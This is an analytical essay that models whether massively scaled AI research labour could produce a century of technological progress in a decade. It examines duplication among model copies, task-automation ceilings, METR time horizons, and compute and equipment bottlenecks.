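Human researchers have had different teachers and hold different hunches, so they spread out across problems without anyone planning it. Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge and habits. If they make the same choices, a million of them might explore little more than a thousand would.

Brainstorming provides clear evidence of duplication. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 were left for each topic, and new ideas became rarer as the list grew. Using models from several companies may not reduce duplication much. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to dozens of models and found that each model repeated itself and that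 different models often gave strikingly similar answers.

Such repetition matters more if it gets worse with scale. If 95% of AI research labour were wasted however many copies were running, companies would need twenty times as many copies to do the same work. At fivefold growth a year, that would delay progress by less than two years. If the wasted share kept rising as companies added copies, λ would be lower. The brainstorming results look more like the second case.

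They also come from a setting that encourages repetition, because little in it pushed the model to explore the less obvious parts of a topic. A research organisation could give each copy different papers to read, assign it a different approach, or keep a shared record of everything the copies had tried. Copies inside one company would also have no reason to hide unfinished work from each other, as competing human laboratories often do.

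Repeated ideas also add little cost if someone catches them before testing. Suppose an idea costs $1 to write down and $1,000 to test. Writing twenty ideas to find one new one then adds only about 2% to the cost. Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. If every copy makes the same mistaken assumption about an experiment, comparing their proposals won't reveal it, and neither will asking another copy to check the result.

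Experiments with repeated attempts give a rough idea of how quickly the gains shrink. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) let a model try real software problems many times. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. So 250 times the work solved about 3.5 times as many problems, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.23.

That figure is probably too low for research. The model worked on a fixed list of problems, so its score could not exceed 100%, whereas researchers who finish one problem can move on to another. Each attempt also started without learning from failed ones. On the other hand, automatic tests identified the correct solutions, and most research questions have no such test. On problems without automatic tests, common methods of picking the best answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though the model was still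 producing new correct answers.

Dividing work among agents can even make the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and token budgets. On a financial analysis task that splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every type of team did between 39% and 70% worse. The experiments held the amount of work fixed, so they don't show what happens when a company adds more. But they make it likely that λ will differ a great deal between fields and be high only where someone has found a good way to divide the problem.

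### How much the parameters matter

The table shows how many years' worth of progress a decade would bring for different values of λ. Research effort starts at the present human level. In all but the last column, β changes along with λ so that the ratio between them stays at about 0.31, to match the historical record.

| λ | β that fits history | Effort doubles every year | Effort grows fivefold a year | Effort grows eightfold a year | Fivefold growth, with β kept at 2.4 |
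|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 102 | 310 | 421 | 404 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 81 | 279 | 388 | 279 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 51 | 218 | 322 | 159 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 24 | 86 | 150 | 54 |

If we are unsure about λ for human researchers, the columns that keep the ratio fixed are the right ones. In those columns, a lower λ mainly delays the gain. With fivefold growth, the first century of progress takes 5.5 years at the usual value of λ, 4.8 if λ is 1, 6.9 if it is 0.5 and 10.6 if it is 0.25. Once progress reaches its steady rate, each further century of progress takes the same time whatever the value of λ.

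The last column applies if AI copies duplicate one another more than human researchers do. History then still tells us how quickly problems get harder, so β stays at 2.4 while λ falls, and the loss is permanent. If humans have a λ of 0.75 and AI copies have 0.5, fivefold growth brings 159 years of progress in the decade, which is still well over a century. At 0.25 it brings only 54. (The column treats the whole workforce as AI, which is nearly true within two or three years of parity.)

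Faster growth in AI labour also means that the estimates can be further off without undermining the argument. With eightfold growth, which is near the current estimate for AI of fixed ability, a century of progress in a decade is still possible even if λ is 0.25, as long as the ratio holds.

### From 4% growth to 400%

Economists fitted λ and β to a period in which research effort grew by about 4% a year, whereas fivefold growth is 400% a year. Extrapolating to that rate is much riskier for λ than for β.

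A century's worth of progress would raise the technology level by about as much as it rose between 1930 and 2015, so research problems would become harder by about as much as economists have already observed. But if research effort grew fivefold a year, it would be about 7,000 times its present level by the time that progress was complete, whereas it rose roughly thirtyfold from 1930 to 2015. AI labour would match that thirtyfold rise in just over two years, and by then it would have brought only about nine years' worth of progress. Nearly all of the predicted speed-up therefore comes from a scale of effort for which there are no data.

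We can test how much depends on this by letting λ fall as effort grows. Suppose λ is 0.75 until research effort reaches a hundred times today's level, then 0.25. Effort would reach that level in a little under three years at fivefold annual growth. With β still at 2.4, the decade would produce roughly 124 years' worth of progress. If researchers added after the hundredfold increase contributed nothing, the total would be about 71 years' worth, or about 31 if the cutoff came after a tenfold increase.

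A century of progress in a decade therefore requires extra researchers to remain of some use well beyond a hundredfold increase, but it does not require λ to stay at 0.75 all the way to a ten million-fold increase. Even with the tenfold ceiling, progress would average about three times its current speed over the decade.

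## Can more copies make up for what each copy cannot do?

The production function represents research effort as a single number, S, which assumes that enough weaker researchers can replace any stronger one. If one person contributes a hundredth as much as another, a hundred such people can do the same job. The duplication parameter lowers the value of extra effort, but still treats all effort as the same kind.

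Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Yet some number of them could if research effort lay on a single scale. More students could write more code and run more tests, but they might never have an idea worth coding and testing.

The same question arises for copies of an AI, because counting them in researcher-equivalents also puts them on a single scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If a single scale is accurate, AI labour growing fivefold a year would make up a 300-fold difference in about three and a half years. But if exceptional researchers do things that others cannot do at all, adding more copies that cannot do them either would never make up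 the difference.

### A crowd against a champion

In Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the World, about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. They lost after 62 moves, but played far better than any of them could have alone. Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and gained a decisive advantage only after move 51.

In *Kasparov versus the World*, Michael Nielsen attributes the crowd's strength to how it organised itself. Microsoft, which ran the event, set up a discussion forum. One of the official advisers, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, collected the best ideas from the forum and from stronger players elsewhere. She published a tree of possible moves, with the arguments for each and the replies that refuted it. From move 10 to move 50, the World played every move she recommended. In an earlier game with less coordination, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten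 a similar team.

It is hard to say how much the number of voters contributed. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay argued that Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman made the contributions that mattered, and that the voters helped mainly by following them. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions, which Krush combined. Voting alone was a poor filter. On one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Kasparov could also read the World's forum during the game, and Yudkowsky concedes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that this makes Kasparov's victory much weaker evidence against the crowd.

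A larger crowd did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 players, advised by five coaches, drew with Magnus Carlsen, then ranked first in the world, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. On the fifth move, 35% of them voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning the vote. A year earlier, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten about 70,000 players, as Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

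Yudkowsky points out that the World's players could not copy chess skill from one person to another, whereas AIs probably could. If one copy learned to analyse a position as well as Krush, all the copies could soon do so. But copying only spreads skills that at least one AI already has.

### Research as many tasks

Tadepalli replaces the single scale with a four-part model in which research consists of many different tasks. He adapts it from work by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on automation across the economy. He applies it to AI research, but the arithmetic works for any field.

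1. Human researchers can do every task. There are L of them.
2. AI can do a share α of the tasks. This share is its *capability*. (The α in the production function was a different quantity.)
3. *Efficiency* is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Multiplying efficiency by computing power gives X, the supply of AI research labour in researcher-equivalents.
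4. The tasks complement one another, so research needs some of each. Managers assign humans and AI to tasks in whatever way produces the most research.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. More precisely, if one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, the best ratio between them shifts by σ%. If σ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If σ is infinite, the tasks are interchangeable, which is the single-scale case. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, which means that the scarcest tasks limit the total.

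If there is enough AI labour for humans to leave all the automated tasks to AI, total research effort is:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If AI labour is scarcer than that, humans also do some of the automated tasks, and total effort is L + X. The table shows total effort as a multiple of what humans would produce alone, with σ set to 0.61, Tadepalli's central value.

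| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 960 |
| 10,000 times | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

The top row supports the argument from quantity, since AI that can do only half of all research tasks still doubles total effort when it supplies as much labour as humans do. Growth after that depends on the share of tasks AI can do. Increasing AI labour from ten times human labour to 10,000 times raises total effort by less than 40% if AI can do half the tasks, but about 700-fold if it can do 99% of them.

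The top row also shows why capability alone isn't enough. If total AI labour only equals human labour, an AI that can do 99% of tasks adds no more than one that can do 50%, because the same labour is spread over more tasks.

### The ceiling on research

However much AI labour there is, research effort cannot exceed:

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Suppose σ is 0 and humans used to spend half their time on tasks that AI can now do. They can move to the other tasks and do twice as much of them, so total research doubles. After that, more AI labour adds nothing, because the tasks that now limit research are ones AI can't do.

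When σ is higher, abundant work on automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work. For example, a team with few good ideas for experiments could analyse each experiment much more thoroughly. The higher σ raises the ceiling at 50% capability from 2 to about 6.

The last column of the next table gives the AI capability at which the ceiling would be high enough for technology as a whole to make a century of progress in a decade. At the usual values of λ and β, that would require research effort of about 200 times the human-only level throughout the ten years. The column assumes unlimited AI labour from the first day, so if capability stayed fixed, the capability needed would be higher than shown.

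| σ | Ceiling at 50% capability | At 90% | At 99% | Capability needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 93% |
| 0.61 | 6 | 370 | 130,000 | 88% |
| 0.83 | 59 | 760,000 | 580 billion | 60% |

Nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and other growth models use values from 0.5 to 0.67. These values draw on evidence about how easily capital replaces labour in general. The closest evidence from AI research concerns computing power for experiments, and estimates range from about 0 to 2.58, depending on which experiments count. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling. With so little evidence, the conclusion that 90% capability would be enough is much less secure than the conclusion that 50% would not be.

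The formula also assumes that researchers whose tasks AI takes over can do the remaining ones equally well. Radford's case suggests otherwise. If the remaining tasks need rare skills, most of the researchers AI frees up will be little help with them.

If no researchers can switch tasks, the tasks AI cannot do get only the human labour they had before. With σ at 0.61, the ceilings at 50%, 90% and 99% capability then fall to about 3, 37 and 1,300, and the capability needed for a century of progress in a decade rises from 88% to about 97%. With σ at 0, AI then adds nothing to total research until it can do every task. Some researchers could retrain, so the true figures are presumably between those for free movement and those for none.

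### AI's range has to keep widening

The baseline calculation, which holds each AI's ability fixed, therefore works only if AI can already do nearly all of research when it reaches parity. With σ at 0.61, AI that never learned to do more than half the tasks could not raise research effort much above six times the human level. Even if research effort reached that ceiling immediately, the decade would bring only about 28 years' worth of progress.

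AI can avoid this limit without becoming smarter than humans. Capability is the share of *human* research tasks that AI can do, so it reaches 100% when AI can do everything human researchers can. The argument depends on AI getting close to that point, or continuing to approach it as the number of copies grows.

Once AI labour is abundant, total research effort can grow only as fast as the ceiling set by the tasks that only humans can do. Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61, the share of tasks that only humans can do would have to shrink by about a quarter each year. If σ is 0, so that extra work on one task cannot make up for too little work on another, the share would have to shrink by more than half each year.

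### Is the range widening fast enough?

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI capability grows. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. On METR's suite of mostly software tasks, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs.

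He then assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Given the distribution of task lengths, a longer horizon therefore means that AI can do a larger share of the work. In his fitted distribution, each doubling of the horizon moves about 60% of the remaining human-only work to AI. Software progress alone would then shrink the human-only share by about 69% a year, far more than the argument from quantity requires. However, companies achieved that progress while more than doubling their research staff each year.

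Tadepalli asks whether the software feedback loop can sustain itself. Forethought's model of the loop starts when AI can already do all AI research. Tadepalli instead requires two kinds of return to exceed 1.

*Efficiency returns* are the r of the software loop. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives Tadepalli's value of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). *Capability returns* are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, estimated at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). At that value, each doubling of effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold, but research reaches the new ceiling only if AI labour is abundant enough.

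To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on published estimates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

The 49% depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, some of which have little evidence behind them, so it is not the probability that progress in AI will become self-sustaining. For example, he treats every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely because nobody has measured σ. The published estimates of efficiency growth also measure different things over different periods. The lowest, which leaves out gains that depend on the size of the model, is about 9% a year, while the highest is 3.2-fold. Other reasonable ranges could change the 49% substantially.

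Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. I find this less convincing than 80% sounds, because it relies on the weaker of his two measurements.

### What time horizons leave out

Taken literally, the fitted distribution implies that an AI with a 16-hour horizon, which completes two-day software tasks half the time, could do 88% of the work in AI research. With σ at 0.61, enough copies of it could then raise research effort to more than 200 times the human level. That is a lot to infer from its success rate on software tasks.

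The data include few long tasks, which probably explains this result. Tadepalli used 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Only fifteen took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its suite take at least eight hours, but it has measured times for only five of them. Research projects often take months. A project can sometimes be divided into tasks of a few hours each, but deciding how to divide it may be something AI can't yet do.

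A task's length also doesn't fully measure its difficulty. METR's tasks have a clearly defined scope, need little outside context and can be scored automatically. METR rates them on sixteen features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three. An AI that can write software for days might still be bad at choosing the next experiment, even though a researcher might make that choice in an hour.

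The capability estimate can withstand some error. Capability returns are still about 1.4 if long tasks make up as much of the work as Tadepalli's least favourable fit implies, or if σ is 0 instead. If both are true, returns fall to about 0.5.

A direct count of the tasks AI can do would be better evidence than estimates based on time horizons. Anthropic has sorted its own model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the totals, so outside researchers can't yet use the ratings to check those estimates.

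The model still uses a single scale within each task, where Tadepalli treats better work as equivalent to more work. A new AI that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, and so does one that chooses research directions better than any human. Tadepalli considers this assumption more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole. That is reasonable for debugging, but choosing a research direction is also a single task, and many mediocre choices may not substitute for a good one.

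Finally, the model includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not the computing power they would need for experiments, so progress could stall even if both conditions held.

### Turning quantity into quality

Companies can also use extra copies to get better work. They can run many attempts at the same problem and keep the best, have some copies check the work of others, or let each copy reason for longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that doubling the computing power for running AI can double each AI researcher's reasoning time instead of the number of researchers. All three methods may let AI do tasks it otherwise couldn't, but they use more labour on each task.

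A simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Tadepalli cites, helps to estimate how many attempts an AI would need to complete a long task. Suppose the AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each part of a task that would take a human an hour. If it completes half of all eight-hour tasks, it completes about one in a thousand 80-hour tasks and one in a million 160-hour tasks. Each extra eight hours doubles the average number of attempts needed for one success.

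At that rate, an eightfold increase in AI labour, which is three doublings, adds only about 24 hours of task length. If METR's trend continued, better AI would raise the eight-hour horizon to about 55 hours in the same year. Repeating whole projects is therefore a very inefficient substitute for better AI.

Checking work along the way can greatly reduce the labour a project needs. Suppose an 80-hour project divides into ten eight-hour stages, and someone can reliably tell whether each stage has succeeded. If each stage takes two attempts on average, the project takes about 160 hours of work, compared with about 80,000 without checks along the way.

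With AI labour growing eightfold a year, adding copies may make up for what each copy cannot do, even if it takes a great many of them. If a task takes a thousand times as much AI labour as one within AI's normal range, that growth makes up the difference in a little over three years. A millionfold difference takes less than seven. Tasks that need far too much labour at parity could become feasible within the decade, provided that AI sometimes produces a right answer and someone can recognise it.

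Neither condition always holds. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text. Running it a million times would have been a hopeless way to get the answers about science and law that GPT-4 later gave. If an AI lacks an idea needed to solve a problem, its chance of success may be close to zero on every attempt.

Longer reasoning has an advantage over repeated attempts because each step can build on the one before. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine. But extra time doesn't provide every kind of understanding. In one of his thought experiments, an immortal person who cannot understand linear algebra uses pencil and paper to simulate a machine that simulates the mathematician John von Neumann. The simulation could solve linear algebra problems, but the person still wouldn't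 understand the subject. Time can therefore replace ability in principle, but in this case it would take an absurd amount of work and somebody else would have to supply the instructions.

Recognising a right answer can be as hard as producing one. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and a checker accepts every correct result but also 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about ten wrong results for each correct one, and running more copies produces more of both without improving the ratio. A second check by another copy helps little if the copies miss the same errors.

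Tests and formal proofs can check work in software and mathematics very reliably. In chess, Krush could rule out a bad move by showing the reply that refuted it. Researchers have no comparable way to decide whether a question is worth five years of work or whether a surprising result points to a new theory. If humans have to make those judgements, that work remains part of the human-only share, and each additional copy gives the same people more proposals to judge.

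## Do experiments, equipment and waiting cap the speed-up?

Even AI that could do every cognitive task in research would need materials, equipment and time for experiments, which copying software doesn't provide. A chemist with an idea for a better battery has to obtain materials, build a cell, and charge and discharge it hundreds of times. A million AI chemists would need far more benches, instruments and manual labour to test their ideas, and each cell would take just as long to charge.

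MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and waiting will slow progress. When equipment is limited, each addition of AI labour is less useful than the last, and some experiments, such as drug trials in people, are hard to speed up. They still think that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, are less confident. They warn that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments and setting up supply chains for specialised materials take time.

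### The answer in numbers

MacAskill and Moorhouse put their answer in a footnote, which splits research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical inputs, P, meaning equipment and manual work:

S = C^0.7 P^0.3

One model treats research effort as a Cobb–Douglas function of cognitive labour and physical inputs. If physical inputs stay fixed, 1% more cognitive labour raises research effort by 0.7%. The 0.7 comes from US National Science Foundation data, in which about 70% of spending on research and development pays for labour.

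For technology to start improving ten times as fast, research effort has to rise 21.5-fold. Cognitive labour would have to rise by the same factor if it were the only input, but with physical inputs fixed it has to rise 80-fold, or 3.7 times as much. To keep up the pace after that, cognitive labour has to grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. When AI labour is growing fivefold a year, the extra factor of 3.7 delays the speed-up by about ten months.

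Physical limits reduce progress more over a whole decade, but the conclusion still holds. If AI labour grows fivefold a year, the decade brings about 171 years' worth of progress, compared with 279 if physical inputs don't matter. To achieve a century of progress in a decade, AI labour must grow about 3.1-fold a year, rather than 2.2-fold without physical limits. That is about an 80,000-fold rise over ten years, thirty times the rise needed without those limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for only ten times as much in their main text, which is less cautious than their footnote. Fivefold annual growth would exceed either figure, since it multiplies AI labour ten million-fold over the decade.

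The 70% share is questionable, because wages pay for physical work, such as culturing cells and repairing instruments, as well as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also take over some of the work now counted as non-labour spending. The exact share doesn't matter very much, since fivefold growth would still produce about 103 years' worth of progress in the decade if cognitive work had a share of only 50%.

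### If thinking cannot replace equipment

The Cobb–Douglas form matters much more than the share. It sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at exactly 1, so extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Under this formula, if the world lost 99% of its laboratories, it could restore its research effort by employing about seven times as many researchers, which is hard to believe for chemistry.

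The more general formula, which has the same shape as the one Tadepalli uses for cognitive tasks, allows other values of σ:

S = [0.7 C^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.3 P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

C, P and S are multiples of today's levels. If σ is below 1 and P stays at 1, research effort can never exceed 0.3^(−σ/(1−σ)), however much AI labour there is. The table shows this ceiling and its effect on the pace of progress. The last column assumes AI labour grows fivefold a year from the present human level, with the usual values of λ and β.

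| σ | Ceiling on research effort | Ceiling on the pace of progress at today's technology level | Years' worth of progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 times today's | 2.5 times today's | 18 |
| 0.7 | 17 times | 8 times | 35 |
| 0.8 | 123 times | 37 times | 59 |
| 0.9 | 51,000 times | 3,400 times | 109 |
| 1 | none | none | 171 |

A tenfold speed-up is possible only if σ is above about 0.72. A century of progress in a decade requires a higher value, close to 0.9, because problems get harder and AI labour takes time to build up. Faster growth in AI labour helps little. At eightfold growth, the decade brings 66 years of progress if σ is 0.8 and 137 years if it is 0.9.

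MacAskill and Moorhouse's reassurance therefore comes mostly from setting σ at 1, a value they offer no evidence for. But the table is calculated with physical inputs fixed at today's level for ten years, which is too pessimistic if AI makes new equipment very valuable.

### Jones's returns to intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models AI as one kind of research machine, alongside microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

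Jones uses the model to measure what Amodei called the "marginal returns to intelligence". For a small improvement, the return equals the share of research spending that goes on machines. That share is at most about a third, so making every research machine 1% more productive would speed up progress by at most about a third of 1%. The returns shrink for large improvements. If σ is 0.5, making today's research machines infinitely productive would speed up progress only 2.25-fold. If AI could do just half of those machines' work, the gain would be 1.44-fold.

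Automating more human research tasks has a much larger effect. With the same σ, infinitely productive AI could speed up progress at most fourfold if it automated a quarter of the research tasks people do now, and up to 225-fold if it automated 90%. A tenfold speed-up requires AI that can do at least about half of these tasks. If AI did 80% of them, it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines to achieve this.

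Jones writes about intelligence, but his results also apply to the quantity of AI labour. In his model, the effect of AI depends on how much work a dollar buys, so halving the cost of an equally able AI has the same effect as doubling what each AI can do.

Jones's ceilings are higher than those in the table because he assumes laboratories can move money to whatever is scarce. Suppose σ is 0.5, physical inputs take 30% of a laboratory's budget and thinking becomes free. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on physical inputs and buy 3.3 times as much of them, which raises the ceiling on its research effort from 3.3 times today's level to 11 times. One laboratory could do this fairly easily. Jones also assumes that laboratories' purchases don't affect prices, but if every laboratory tried this at once, equipment prices would rise and manufacturers would need years to catch up.

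His best evidence for σ comes from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found a median σ of about 0.5. But the study measured σ from differences between the people on a project, so the estimate may not apply to replacing equipment with AI.

Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like as much. He makes the same point about AlphaFold and drug design. These examples show that improving a single task has limited effects, but they don't show that σ is far below 1. Even with Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1), if regressions made up 5% of an economist's costs and became ten million times cheaper, economics would speed up only 2.2-fold.

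### Computing power for AI experiments

Researchers have studied the problem most closely in AI itself, where experiments run in data centres. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes computing power.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers.

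MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula gives a larger speed-up. With a 70% share for cognitive work and a λ of 0.75, 900 times as much labour would make progress about 36 times as fast. But labour takes a smaller share of costs in AI than in research generally. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, the same formula gives a speed-up of 5.5, well inside the range of the guesses. The interviews are therefore compatible with Cobb–Douglas, but they suggest a 70% share is far too high for AI research.

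They are also weak evidence. The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks and think the five represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before anyone had seen AI agents do much research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from what companies bought, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher if the two can easily replace each other, but the ratio should hardly have changed if research needs them in fixed proportions.

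Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that AI labour could replace computing power without limit. Their second estimate assumed that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model. Such an experiment needs more computing power every year, and its price has risen faster than wages even though each calculation has become cheaper. When they counted experiments of that size instead of calculations, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

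The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which is one of the two inputs in the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. The results would be biased if the ratio of research to training computing power changed over time, but not if it were constant at some value other than a third. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

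### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can, more efficient algorithms let them run more useful experiments on the same chips. Otherwise, the number of useful experiments stays the same, because every improvement in efficiency also makes the next frontier model larger.

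One person Forethought interviewed noted that some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. For example, training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, though it works for GPT-4. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the methods for doing so.

Tom Davidson argued in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, that computing power would matter only late in a software feedback loop. He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had used an estimate of σ from American manufacturing of about 0.7. If labour and computing power have equal weight, that value implies that no amount of AI labour could make AI software improve more than about six times as fast as it does now.

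Davidson finds it implausible that the limit is below ten times the present pace. AI researchers with almost unlimited time could improve every part of the process, stop failing experiments early and design much better ones, whereas a washing machine factory couldn't use extra thinking to the same extent. He puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the limit at 32 times the present pace or higher. Within that range, the shortage of computing power makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

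His best evidence is that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed, even though the world can now run far fewer experiments near the frontier than it could ten years ago. Experiments have become scarcer because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If these large experiments were indispensable, progress should have slowed. Growth in the number of researchers may have made up for the loss, but that would mean labour can replace large experiments to some extent.

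Some of his other arguments don't support the argument from quantity. One is that manufacturing estimates leave out the effect of workers becoming smarter. He also describes the post as quickly written, and gives only a 10–40% chance that software progress alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

A reader's comment on the post points out that the formula behind all these ceilings, including those in the table, assumes that labour and equipment start in balance. Yet computing power for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since 2012, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If researchers were not already short of computing power in 2012, labour may now be the scarce input, and a large increase in AI labour could speed up progress a great deal before it reached any ceiling.

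A shortage of computing power does the most damage to a feedback loop when the stock of chips is fixed. When companies keep buying chips, the number available for experiments grows too. If that number doubled every year, research effort could also double every year, even if labour could not replace experiments at all. This assumes that experiments would not have to grow along with the largest models.

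### More from each experiment

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that plentiful thinking would make scarce equipment more productive. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best ones and analysing the results.

Choosing experiments better could bring large gains in fields where most experiments fail. Suppose one drug candidate in ten succeeds in human trials. If AI researchers could choose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. But the success rate cannot rise above 100%, so better choices could produce at most ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials.

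The AI researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much better they could get at choosing experiments. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that more AI labour might find more of them. Another thought that many people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose.

Researchers could also reuse existing data or replace some physical experiments with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that simulation could help in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics. However, a simulation is useful only where it matches reality, and researchers need experiments to check where it does. One of Forethought's interviewees made this point about robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, which all need real-world data that arrives very slowly compared with the speed of AI thinking. The interviewee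 suggested using AI labour to design laboratories that give faster physical feedback, which might look very different from those built for human staff.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give no measurements of how much any of these methods would help. Better choices and better simulations are reasons to think σ is higher than a comparison with factories would suggest, but nobody knows whether it is as high as 0.9.

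### More equipment and more hands

If AI made cognitive work cheap, governments and companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. People who had lost such work to AI could run experiments under its direction, and robots could later replace them.

Suppose AI labour is unlimited from the first day. Fitting a century of progress into the next ten years would then require physical inputs to grow by about 90% a year if σ is 0.5, 55% if it is 0.7, and 14% if it is 0.8. Over the decade, growth of 90% a year would multiply physical inputs about 630-fold, while growth of 14% a year would multiply them less than fourfold.

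Retraining researchers to do physical work full time could quickly add a lot of labour, but only once. If they now spend half their time on physical work, this would double the amount they do.

The number of robots could keep growing. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories build more automated factories, and their number grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year. If research equipment and the robots to operate it grew at that rate from the start, and AI labour were again unlimited, a decade would bring about 42 years' worth of progress at the normal pace if σ is 0.5, 75 if it is 0.7, and 122 if it is 0.8.

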